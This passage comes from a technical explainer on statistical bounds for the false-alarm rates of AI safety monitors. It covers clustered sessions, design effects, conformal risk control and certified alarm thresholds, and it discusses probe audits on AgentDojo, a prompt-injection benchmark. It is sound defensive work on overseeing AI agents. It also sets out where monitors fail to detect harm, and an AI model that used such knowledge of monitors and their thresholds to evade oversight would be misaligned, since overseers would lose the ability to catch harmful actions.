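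A developer who wants to make a claim about harmless work in general therefore does better to spread a fixed number of runs over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues consider 400 runs and assume that the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Running 400 tasks once each would lower it further. If the attack test had run 720 independently drawn scenarios once each and no attack had succeeded, it would have supported the bound of 0.4% for scenarios of that kind in general.

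## Computing a bound from correlated sessions

Once a test is over, the developer can no longer spread its runs over more tasks, and has to compute a bound that allows for the correlation in the data. Two versions of the invented test show how much the choice of method matters. Both have 300 harmless sessions of 20 turns. In the clean version, the monitor raises no alarm on any of the 6,000 turns. In the other version it raises 12 false alarms, four in each of three sessions. The methods give these one-sided 95% upper bounds on the false-alarm rate per turn:

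| Method | No alarms | 12 alarms in three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all turns as independent | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Divide by the design effect | 0.24% (assuming ρ = 0.2) | 0.51% |
| Clustered standard error | 0 | 0.39% |
| Resample whole sessions | 0 | 0.40% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.2 | 0.13% | 0.34% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ unknown | 0.57% | 0.95% |
| Count each session once | 0.99% | 2.56% |

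Even without the two zeros, the largest bound for the clean version is 20 times the smallest. The bounds differ because the methods make different assumptions about how the turns of a session are related.

### Counting each session once

The developer applies the exact bound to the number of sessions with at least one alarm, which gives the same 0.99% and 2.56% as in the earlier sections. The only assumption is that the sessions are independent draws from the traffic the claim covers.

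If the tolerance is per session, this is the bound the developer needs. If all sessions have the same length, it is also a valid bound on the rate per turn, however the turns of a session are related. To see why, let X be the number of alarms in a session of m turns. The share of its turns with an alarm, X/m, is 0 if the session has no alarm and at most 1 if it has any, so

X/m ≤ 1 if the session has an alarm, and X/m = 0 if it has none

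Over all sessions, the left-hand sides average p, the false-alarm rate per turn, and the right-hand sides average at most q, the share of sessions with an alarm, so p ≤ q. The upper bound is at or above q in at least 95% of tests, so in those tests it is also at or above p.

When a test produces no false alarms, an upper bound below 0.99% per turn is valid only with an assumption about how the turns in a session are related. If all the turns in a session share one outcome, the per-turn rate p equals the per-session rate q, and a monitor with a per-turn rate of 0.99% would still produce no false alarms in 5% of tests.

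The proof works only if all sessions have the same length. Suppose one session in 100 has 1,000 turns and every turn raises an alarm, while the others have 10 turns each and no alarms. Only 1% of sessions have an alarm, but about half of all turns do. When lengths differ, a bound computed from the number of sessions with an alarm still holds for the average session's share of alarmed turns, but not for the alarmed share of all turns.

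Counting sessions gives a loose per-turn bound when alarmed sessions contain only a few alarms. The developer can instead pick one turn at random from each of the 300 sessions and apply the exact bound to that sample, which is valid however turns within a session depend on each other. In the version with 12 alarms, the sample would contain no alarms about 51% of the time, giving a bound of 0.99%, and one alarm about 38% of the time, giving a bound of 1.6%. The bound is valid only if the developer draws the sample once and keeps the result.

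### Dividing by the design effect

To get a lower bound, the developer has to assume something about the correlation. Developers usually choose a value for the intraclass correlation ρ, divide both the number of turns and the number of alarms by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and put the results into the Wilson or exact formula. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is again 4.8, and the exact bound for the clean version is 0.24%.

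A clean test gives no estimate of ρ, so the developer has to assume a value or take one from other data. The developer should do this before the test, because a lower ρ gives a lower bound and a value chosen afterward could be picked to make the monitor pass. Reporting the value of ρ above which the claim would fail also helps. With a tolerance of 0.1% per turn, for example, the clean version passes only if ρ is at most about 0.05.

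One way to borrow a value is to lower the monitor's threshold until some alarms appear and measure how they cluster. Another is to measure the correlation between the monitor's scores, which exist even when there are no alarms. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that both can mislead. Noonan used a question-answering model to score 11,873 reading questions, grouped by paragraph. The scores within a paragraph had almost no correlation (−0.003), but whether a score was above the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.064. In a different collection of documents, the correlation of such outcomes fell from 0.135 with the cutoff at the median to 0.027 at the 95th percentile.

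The correlation does not always fall as alarms become rarer, so a developer can't assume that an estimate from a lower threshold is high enough. The best source for the estimate is an earlier test of the same monitor that produced alarms at the same threshold on similar sessions.

When sessions differ in length, the developer should use the design effect for clusters of unequal size, which gives long sessions more weight. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) treats the average session length as a reasonable approximation, but Noonan shows that using it understates the variance whenever ρ is positive.

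### Clustered standard errors

When a test does produce alarms, the developer can measure the clustering directly. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the standard error for independent turns, s_ic is 1 if turn i of session c set off the monitor and 0 if not, and s̄ is the observed rate. The sums run over all sessions and over all ordered pairs of different turns within each. If alarms cluster within sessions, both turns in many pairs lie on the same side of s̄, so their products are positive. The formula assumes that sessions are independent but allows any pattern of correlation within them.

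Apart from a negligible correction, the whole expression simplifies to

SE² = (1/n²) · Σ_c (alarms in session c − expected alarms in session c)²

In the version with 12 alarms, the observed rate is 0.2%, or an average of 0.04 alarms per session. Each of the three alarmed sessions has 3.96 more than that, and each of the 297 others has 0.04 fewer. The squares of these differences add up to 47.5, which gives a standard error of 0.115 percentage points. If turns were independent, it would be 0.058 points. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these two standard errors, 3.97.

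Adding and subtracting 1.96 clustered standard errors gives an interval of −0.03% to 0.43%. This interval has the same faults as the textbook interval for independent data because it also relies on the symmetric normal curve. The developer can get a better interval by using the design effect in the Wilson formula. Dividing by the design effect reduces the 6,000 turns to an effective 1,512 and the 12 alarms to about three, which gives an interval of 0.07% to 0.58%. The naive Wilson interval, which treats all turns as independent, is 0.11% to 0.35%.

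*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) builds a Wilson interval in much the same way, but estimates ρ by analysis of variance, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation within them. For the 12 alarms, this gives a ρ of 0.157 and almost the same design effect, 3.98. A quick check on ρ is the share of other turns in an alarm's session that also have alarms, which is 3 of 19, or 0.158.

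Three sessions are too few to estimate a design effect reliably. If 10 of the 12 alarms had occurred in one session and one in each of two others, the design effect would have been 8.5 and the upper end of the interval 0.89%. A developer who by chance sampled three sessions with few alarms would underestimate both the rate and its uncertainty.

In the clean version, every difference in the formula is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too.

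### Resampling whole sessions

A cluster bootstrap draws 300 sessions at random, with replacement, from the 300 in the test and keeps all 20 turns of each session it draws. The developer computes the alarm rate for that sample, repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times, and takes the 95th percentile of the rates as the upper bound. Drawing individual turns instead would ignore the correlation between turns in the same session.

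The bootstrap assumes that the observed sessions represent the population well, which is doubtful when only three of them have alarms. A resample contains three alarmed sessions on average, each with four alarms. The 95th percentile is six alarmed sessions, which gives 24 alarms in 6,000 turns and a bound of 0.40%. This is too low for the same reason as the bootstrap bound for three alarms in 300 independent units. In the clean version, no resample contains an alarm, so the bound is zero.

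To prevent zero-width intervals, Anglin proposes adding a made-up participant with one success and one failure before resampling. For the clean version, this means adding a pseudo-session of two turns, one of them with an alarm. At the 95th percentile, the resample contains the pseudo-session three times, which gives three alarms in about 6,000 turns, or 0.05%, no higher than the bound for independent turns. Anglin designed the fix for small tests of classifiers that make many more errors, and it doesn't replace an assumption about ρ when there are no alarms.

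### The beta-binomial model

A developer can also model the sessions explicitly. In the beta-binomial model, each session has its own false-alarm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and its turns are independent given that rate. A parameter d controls how much the sessions differ, and ρ = 1 ÷ (d + 1). The probability that a session of m turns has no alarm is

P(no alarm) = (1 − dp/d) · (1 − dp/(d + 1)) · … · (1 − dp/(d + m − 1))

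For ρ = 0.2, d is 4. The bound is 0.13%, the value of p at which this probability raised to the 300th power equals 5%.

The design effect gave 0.24% with the same ρ. To see why, let A be the average number of alarms in a session that has any. The rate per turn is then

p = q · A ÷ 20

and a clean test limits q to 0.99%. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.2, many alarmed sessions have only one alarm, so A is about 2.6 and the bound on p is 0.13%. The design effect of 4.8 amounts to setting A at 4.8, which is roughly the average number of alarms in a session found by picking an alarm at random. Sessions with many alarms are more likely to turn up that way, so this average is never smaller than A. The design-effect bound is therefore approximately valid for any pattern of clustering with the assumed ρ, while the lower bound also requires the beta-binomial pattern.

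Suppose every alarmed session has exactly five alarms. Then ρ is about 0.21, and the beta-binomial bound is 0.14%. But a monitor with a rate just above 0.14% would produce a clean test nearly one time in five.

A Bayesian version puts priors on p and d, so the developer doesn't have to fix ρ. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for the overall rate and an exponential prior with mean 1 for d. With these priors, the clean version gives a bound of 0.57% and the version with 12 alarms gives 0.95%. These bounds are high because the prior for d puts 98% probability on ρ being above 0.2, which means strong clustering.

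The bound depends heavily on the assumed ρ. If the developer fixes ρ at 0.16, close to the estimate from the data, the bound for 12 alarms falls to 0.30%. That is slightly below the bound for independent turns, which makes little sense for clustered data. With this ρ, the model predicts an average of 2.3 alarms per session that has any. The three sessions with alarms had four each, and the model attributes the excess to chance, which lowers the estimated rate.

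### What simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues tested their clustered model on simulated exams whose questions were grouped into tasks of varying difficulty. For each simulated data set, they drew an overall success rate between 0 and 100% and a value of d, then a success rate for each task, and finally the answers. They measured coverage as they had for independent questions.

Of the intervals compared, only the one from the clustered Bayesian model had correct coverage at every sample size. The ordinary Wilson, exact and bootstrap intervals don't account for clustering, and their coverage was too low. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard error do account for it, but their coverage was also too low when there was little data.

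The Bayesian model had an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions that it used as priors. The model still did well when they drew the success rate from other distributions or fixed it. But in the fixed-rate tests they drew d from its prior, so these tests don't show how the model performs when real clustering is much weaker or stronger than the prior assumes.

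They did not include the Wilson interval with an effective sample size, and wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for such data. Anglin tested that interval a year later, using a correction from survey statistics. Each test simulated 5 to 50 participants, who each wrote several texts. A classifier labelled about 90% of the texts correctly, with a ρ of about 0.1 between texts by the same person.

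Anglin's correction allows for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from few clusters. It multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)², where t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The correction has almost no effect with 300 clusters, but it reduces the effective sample size by a quarter with 10 clusters and by half with 5.

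With both adjustments, the Wilson interval and its simplified version, the Agresti–Coull interval, had coverage of about 95%. For 20 participants with about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval's coverage was 93.0% with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% when the correction for few clusters was also applied. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was only 91.7%, even with the made-up participant. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples each participant's texts, reached 94.7%.

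So a simple formula can work about as well as a Bayesian model when errors are common, but neither set of simulations shows that this holds for rare alarms. In the version with 12 alarms, Anglin's correction counts 300 clusters and has almost no effect, although nearly all the information about clustering comes from three of them.

### Users, scenarios and models

Turns belong to sessions, and sessions often belong to users. When clusters are nested like this, the developer can apply Miller's formula at the outermost level, with all of a user's turns in one cluster. The sum then includes every pair of turns from the same user, so it covers correlation both within and between that user's sessions. The users must still be independent of each other.

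Suppose the 300 sessions of the invented test came from 30 users with 10 sessions each, and all three sessions with alarms belonged to one user. The design effect would rise from 4 to 11.6, and the Wilson interval, with the correction for 30 clusters, would run from 0.03% to 1.2%. Because only one user had alarms, even the corrected interval is a rough estimate.

In the clean version, the developer could count each user once, which allows for any dependence among a user's sessions. But with no alarms among 30 users, the per-user bound is 9.5%, which is too high to be useful. Assuming a correlation ρ between a user's sessions gives a more practical bound. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 and the 300 sessions count as 207. The per-session bound is then 1.4%, which is above the 1% tolerance, so the monitor fails. It would have passed with 434 sessions and no alarms, still at 10 sessions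 per user.

Runs can also be clustered in two ways at once. If a developer runs 100 scenarios with each of three agent models, every run shares a scenario with two other runs and a model with 99. For a claim about those three models only, the developer can treat each scenario as one unit and count it as alarmed if any of its three runs sets off the monitor. No alarms in 100 scenarios gives a bound of 3.0%, which also bounds the average rate per run, by the same proof as for sessions. For a claim about agent models in general, the test contains only three units, whichever formula the developer uses.

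Mandujano Reyes handles crossed data with a mixed model, a regression in which some effects are fixed and others are random draws. Each agent model has a fixed effect, and clusters and the questions within them have random effects. He fitted it to the answers of six language models to 1,497 exam questions in 14 subjects. Leaving out the effect for individual questions raised the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.30 to 1.57 percentage points, so omitting a level can overstate uncertainty as well as understate it.

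Mixed models are risky when alarms are rare. Mandujano Reyes found that the software can estimate both random-effect variances as zero when binary data are only weakly clustered. The fitted model then treats the data as independent, even though they are clustered. This happened in his own simulation, so he switched to Miller's formula for that part.

### More users or longer sessions

A developer planning a test can often choose between longer sessions and more sessions. Extra turns in the same session, like extra runs of the same task, add less and less information. At ρ = 0.2, a session counts as at most five independent turns, however long it is. If the developer extended the 300 sessions of the invented test from 20 turns to 100, the 30,000 turns would count as about 1,440 independent ones, up from 1,250. Running 1,500 sessions of 20 turns would also produce 30,000 turns, but they would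 count as 6,250 independent ones.

The developer should still let sessions run to their natural length. Cutting them short would remove the later turns, where a monitor that reads the whole conversation may behave differently, so the test would no longer represent real use.

For the same reason, adding users is better than adding sessions per user. In the earlier example, with a ρ of 0.05, 3,000 sessions from 150 users counted as about 1,540 independent sessions. The same number of sessions from 1,000 users would count as about 2,730. A larger group is also more likely to include unusual users. If one user in 100 does work that regularly triggers the monitor, a test with 30 users has a 74% chance of including none of them, while a test with 300 has a 5% chance.

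New users may cost more than extra sessions from existing ones. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of sessions per user is

√((cost of a user ÷ cost of a session) · (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If recruiting a user costs as much as running 10 sessions and ρ is 0.05, this is about 14 sessions. A developer running a small pilot to estimate ρ should sample whole clusters, as Miller advises, because scattered turns include few pairs from the same session.

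### Software

The Python library SciPy computes the Wilson and exact intervals with its `binomtest` function. The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound. The function accepts only whole numbers, and dividing counts by a design effect usually produces fractions, so the developer then has to use the Wilson formula directly or the beta distribution behind the exact bound.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that offers Wilson and exact intervals, as well as a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Chandrahas warns that the two intervals assume independent results, and directs users with correlated data to the bootstrap. This advice fails for a monitor with no observed false alarms, because the cluster bootstrap then returns a bound of zero.

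For the beta-binomial model, Bowyer and colleagues provide a short script and a library called `bayes_evals`. The script draws 10,000 rates uniformly at random between 0 and 100% and weights each by how well it explains the data. In the clean version, only about 60 of them lie below 0.6%, where nearly all the plausible rates are, so the bound would vary noticeably from run to run. A developer whose alarms are rare should use millions of draws or a fine grid of rates near zero. For mixed models, Mandujano Reyes uses the R packages `lme4` and `lmerTest`.

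### Choosing a method

The developer should first find the largest groups of units that may share an outcome, usually the sessions of one user or the runs of one scenario, and treat each group as a cluster. If there are enough clusters to meet the tolerance when each is counted once, counting clusters is the best method because it doesn't require a value for ρ. When the tolerance is per session and the sessions come from different users, the developer can count sessions.

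If counting clusters gives too high a bound and the test produced no alarms, the developer should use the design effect with a value of ρ fixed in the test plan. The developer should also report how large ρ could be before the claim fails. The beta-binomial bound is lower, but the developer needs evidence that alarms follow a beta-binomial distribution.

If at least a few dozen clusters had alarms, the developer can estimate the design effect with Miller's formula and use it in the Wilson or exact formula, with Anglin's correction if there are few clusters. If only a handful did, that estimate is too unstable to support a guarantee, and the developer should either collect more clusters or report a Bayesian bound under several priors for the clustering and accept the monitor only if it passes under all of them.

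## Choosing an alarm threshold that meets the tolerance

The bounds so far assume that the monitor follows a fixed rule that either raises an alarm on a unit or does not. But most monitors output a score, and the false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the developer sets. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more harm, so the developer usually wants the most sensitive threshold that still meets the tolerance. If the developer uses the same data to find that threshold and to compute an ordinary bound, the bound can be too low.

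### Why the ordinary bound can fail

Suppose the monitor in the invented test gives each turn a suspicion score, and the developer records the highest of the 20 scores in each of the 300 harmless sessions. The monitor raises an alarm for a session if its highest score is above the threshold. The developer can use these 300 scores to work out how many false alarms any threshold would have caused.

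The developer looks at the six thresholds that would have caused zero to five false alarms, tries them on some harmful sessions, and keeps the one with the best balance. The exact bound for any one of these thresholds is too low in 5% of tests, but at least one of the six bounds is too low in about 13% of tests, and the developer may well pick that threshold. Suppose the 300 sessions happen to include a smaller share of high-scoring sessions than normal traffic does. The threshold that gives two false alarms, for example, will then be unusually low. It will catch more harmful sessions, so the developer is more likely to choose it, but its true false-alarm rate may be above the bound.

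Choosing among ten versions of a monitor can be worse, for the same reason that repeated attempts weaken a zero-alarm test. If every version has a true rate of 1% and they alarm independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one raises no alarm in the 300 sessions and so gets a bound that is too low.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect in real data. They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as a population and drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes. In each sample they chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of depressed people flagged) and specificity (the share of others not flagged). Sensitivity measured in the same sample was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000.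 A cutoff fixed beforehand had no such bias. Specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, was off by less than a point, but even a half-point error is large when the tolerance is 1%.

### Correcting for the choice

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on a calibration set, meaning labelled data that the developer keeps apart from training and final testing, and to compute the bound on fresh sessions. The exact bound then holds no matter how the developer chose the threshold. But this takes more data and can reject a good threshold. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among 300 calibration sessions and then requires no alarms in 300 new ones, the threshold fails half the time, because the highest of all 600 scores is equally likely to be in either half.

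A developer with several candidates can also test them all on one data set and divide the permitted 5% error among them, as with repeated attempts at a zero-alarm test. The Learn then Test framework works this way. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a variant that avoids dividing the 5%. The developer lists the candidates in advance, tests them in that order, each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

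Someone who wants to see the whole trade-off before choosing a tolerance needs bounds that hold at every threshold at once, such as those in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024). These bounds are higher than bounds for a single threshold. For the six thresholds above, dividing the 5% error probability by six raises the bound for zero false alarms from 0.99% to 1.58%.

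Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that no correction is necessary with a single score and a tolerance fixed in advance. Their rule chooses the most sensitive threshold for which the bounds at that threshold and all stricter ones are within the tolerance. Let t* be the threshold at which the true rate equals the tolerance. The true rate exceeds the tolerance only if the developer chooses a threshold more sensitive than t*, which the rule allows only if the bound at t* is also within the tolerance. Since t* doesn't depend on the data, its bound is within the tolerance in at most 5% of tests.

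If the hypothetical test produces three false alarms, the developer can raise the threshold to the highest score among the 300 sessions and still claim a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, without collecting new sessions. Rewriting the monitor's prompt would require new sessions because it changes the scores.

The proof requires a false-alarm rate that never rises as the threshold becomes harder to cross. The share of sessions with at least one alarm meets this condition, because a session runs the same way until its first alarm, whatever the threshold. The share of sessions that auto mode would stop after three denials in a row may not meet it. A threshold that is easy to cross could block an early command and lead the agent onto a safe path, while a harder one could let that command through and then block three later commands in a row.

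### Conformal risk control

Schirmer and colleagues compare two rules for setting the threshold λ of their monitor, which raises an alarm if the safety score drops below λ at any step. A higher λ means more alarms. Both rules use a calibration set of n safe sequences. R̂(λ) is the share of these sequences that the monitor flags at threshold λ, and p0 is the tolerance.

The first rule, conformal risk control, takes the highest λ for which

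n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ p0

If the monitor would flag k of the n safe sequences, the left-hand side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). The developer in effect adds one more safe sequence, assumes the monitor flags it, and checks whether the flagged share is still within the tolerance.

Suppose the threshold is the lowest score reached by any of 19 safe sequences. A new safe sequence sets off the monitor only if it scores lower than all 19. If the 20 sequences are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new one has a one-in-20 chance of being the lowest, so the false-alarm risk is 5%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result with the same symmetry argument.

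At a tolerance of 5%, the rule needs at least 19 safe sequences, because 1/(n + 1) must be at most 5%. At 1%, it needs at least 99. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that help predict when machines need maintenance, had 50 engines in each half of its calibration data. At a tolerance of 1%, the rule therefore set an infinite threshold and the monitor never intervened.

This rule's 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one. With 19 safe sequences, the true false-alarm rate has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%.

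A larger calibration set brings the true false-alarm rate closer to the tolerance, but the rate still exceeds the tolerance nearly half the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to limit the share of tumour pixels that a program missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits were above 10%. A guarantee about the average is enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of separate monitors and cares about the total number of false alarms, but it is weak for a developer who calibrates a single monitor once.

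### The upper-bound rule

The second rule in the comparison by Schirmer and colleagues is the one from Bates and colleagues. It takes the highest λ for which

U(λ, n, δ) ≤ p0

where U is an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at threshold λ and δ is the permitted chance of error, such as 5%. The true rate is then within the tolerance for all but a share δ of calibration sets.

With the exact binomial bound as U and δ at 5%, the two rules allow these numbers of false alarms in the calibration set at a tolerance of 5%:

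| Safe sequences | Allowed by conformal risk control | Chance that its true rate is above 5% | Allowed by the upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | no valid threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 1 |
| 372 | 17 | 41% | 11 |

Under the upper-bound rule, the chance in the third column would be at most 5% in every row.

Schirmer and colleagues used the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound instead of the exact bound. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour that a program misses. Bates and colleagues advise using the exact bound whenever each outcome is yes or no, as it is for alarms. With three false alarms in 300 sessions, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is 3.04% and the exact bound is 2.56%, so the exact bound would have allowed somewhat more sensitive thresholds.

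### How the two rules performed

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the rules on solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, where wrong answers stood in for harmful sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. Another model scored every step of each solution. They also used two collections of harmful material. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave, and Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, scored each turn. For FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, a small model trained to spot harmful text word by word provided the score.

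They compared both rules with two versions of e-valuator, a more complex method from 2025. At each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be if the answer were wrong than if it were right. Its "anytime" version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1 divided by the tolerance, or 20 for a tolerance of 5%. The other version sets the alarm threshold using additional correct solutions.

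Over ten runs, both simple rules and the second version of e-valuator met their false-alarm guarantees on all the data sets. The anytime version exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at tolerances of 5% and 10%, possibly because its guarantee holds for the true ratio, whereas the program estimates the ratio from data. The anytime version also caught more wrong answers than the other methods at low tolerances, but this was partly because it exceeded its false-alarm limit.

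Conformal risk control caught more wrong answers than the upper-bound rule, as its looser guarantee would suggest. On the mathematics problems, both methods caught wrong answers after about half the steps, while e-valuator caught more than either but much later. An early alarm matters if the monitor is meant to stop an agent before it does damage.

The quality of the score affected detection more than the choice of rule did. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful sequences in FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained on that kind of data, but less than 80% of those in the Red Teaming data. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the step scores for Mistral's solutions with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a tolerance of about 30%, this reduced detection from over 90% to about 50%. The tolerances in that comparison ran from 5% to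 50%, so the experiments provide little evidence about monitors whose false-alarm rate must stay below 1%.

### The highest score per unit

Gao applies the upper-bound idea to agents by reducing each harmless unit to its highest suspicion score. The developer sorts these scores for m independent harmless units from highest to lowest, sets the threshold at the rth highest, and alarms only on scores strictly above it. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is

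upper bound = 95% point of Beta(r, m − r + 1)

Exactly r − 1 calibration units score above the rth highest score if there are no ties, and this formula is the exact bound for r − 1 false alarms in m units. The developer uses the largest r whose bound is within the tolerance.

Tong, Feng and Li (2018) had already developed this method for problems such as disease diagnosis and spam detection in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*. They give the chance that a threshold's true false-alarm rate exceeds the tolerance, which in the notation used here is the binomial probability of r − 1 or fewer false alarms among m units if the true rate equals the tolerance. With 100 units and a tolerance of 5%, this chance is 3.7% with the threshold at the second-highest score and 11.8% at the third-highest, so the second-highest is the most sensitive valid choice.

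If the bound exceeds the tolerance even at the highest score, no valid threshold exists. At 95% confidence, the method therefore needs as many units as a test with no false alarms, which is 59 for a tolerance of 5% and 29 for 10%. The units must also be independent, so if several sessions come from the same user, the safe approach is to use only that user's highest score.

Some monitors give many units the same score, so many scores can tie with the threshold. The bound stays valid if the monitor alarms only on scores strictly above the threshold, but a rounding error can make a tied score count as above it. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which studies monitors that warn of failing agent runs, reports that comparing scores at too low a numerical precision triggered alarms on tied scores and raised the false-alarm rate in several runs.

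### Gao's four settings

Gao used the method in four settings to audit probes, which read a model's internal activations. In the first, the probe detects whether a user's input concerns a high-stakes situation. In the second, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. The third uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, and the probe predicts whether the agent will follow them. The fourth uses ST-WebAgentBench, where the probe predicts whether a browser agent will fail its task. In each setting, the event that the probe should detect takes the place of harm.

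The main activation probe gave these results at 95% confidence:

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | Tolerance | Certified bound | False-alarm rate in the test | Harmful units caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 5% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 10% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
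| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 4.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | none | monitor off | monitor off |

In ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 units were too few for either tolerance, so the monitor abstained and raised no false alarms. Gao does not count this as a success. Conformal risk control would have accepted these 23 units at a tolerance of 5%, but with a 31% chance that the true false-alarm rate was above 5%.

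In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data. Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762 and found similar results, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% and a detection rate of 70.7% at the 5% tolerance.

### The failed certificate on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo at the 10% tolerance, Gao calculated the threshold correctly, but the false-alarm rate still exceeded the tolerance. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. A new case from the same source would exceed it with an average probability of 5 in 101, so about four false alarms were expected among the 75 harmless test cases. There were 14. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of 14 or more would have been only 0.0017. Multiplying by six, to allow for the six combinations of setting and tolerance in the audit that had a usable threshold,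 raises this to only about 1%.

Gao concludes that the test cases differed from the calibration cases, although the agent, probe and threshold stayed the same. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but AgentDojo groups its cases into suites, each built around an application such as Slack, and several cases can share a user task. This clustering may account for part of the excess.

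The false-alarm rate also seemed to vary between suites. A monitor that reads the visible text instead of activations raised two false alarms at the 5% tolerance, both in the Slack suite. That is 14.3% of the harmless Slack cases but 2.7% of all harmless cases. All the correct detections at this tolerance were also in Slack. Two false alarms are weak evidence of a difference between suites, and both would fall in Slack by chance about 3% of the time. However, the bound on the overall rate would allow false alarms to concentrate in one suite like this.

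An operator who wants protection for every suite has to calibrate a separate threshold for each one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for each kind of field in an agent's tool calls, pooling the kinds that have too little data. It limits missed violations instead of false alarms, but the same approach would work here. For a tolerance of 5%, each of AgentDojo's four suites would need 59 harmless cases of its own, or 86 for all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence.

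The results also depend on the unit being counted. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold. Of the 82 test cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they counted as both harmless and harmful. Grouping attempts this way suits a system that retries tasks, but not one that runs each task once or stops at the first alarm. With one attempt per case and a new threshold, the text monitor caught 35.7% of harmful cases at the 5% tolerance, compared with 5.3% for ten attempts. At the 10% tolerance, its false-alarm rate was 8.8% instead of 20%.

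These are small samples from a study by a single author. The AgentDojo test had 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and the single-attempt comparison had only 14. Both agent settings used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered one type of attack. Gao did not choose the four settings at random, so they can't show how often certified thresholds fail in practice.

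### What a certified threshold costs in detection

Developers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful unit scores higher than a random harmless one. A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that the operator could not use. When Gao combined the probe with the text monitor, the AUROC was 0.957 for high-stakes inputs and 0.935 for refusals, but at the 5% tolerance the combined monitors caught only 64.2% of the high-stakes inputs and 71.9% of the refusals. On AgentDojo, a different version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at that tolerance.

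A developer who cares about one tolerance may do better to train the probe for it. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained the probe to separate the scores well where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% tolerance rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the false-alarm rate fell. The same approach failed at 5%, where detection dropped from 71.9% to 57.4%.

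Part of the loss in detection comes from the margin for sampling error that the certificate requires. For refusals, Gao also tried a threshold without that margin. At the 10% tolerance, it caught 81.3% of refusals, compared with 77.8% for the certified threshold, but its false-alarm rate was 11.4%. At 5%, leaving out the margin raised detection only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Most of the refusals the monitor missed at 5% had scores no higher than those of many harmless requests.

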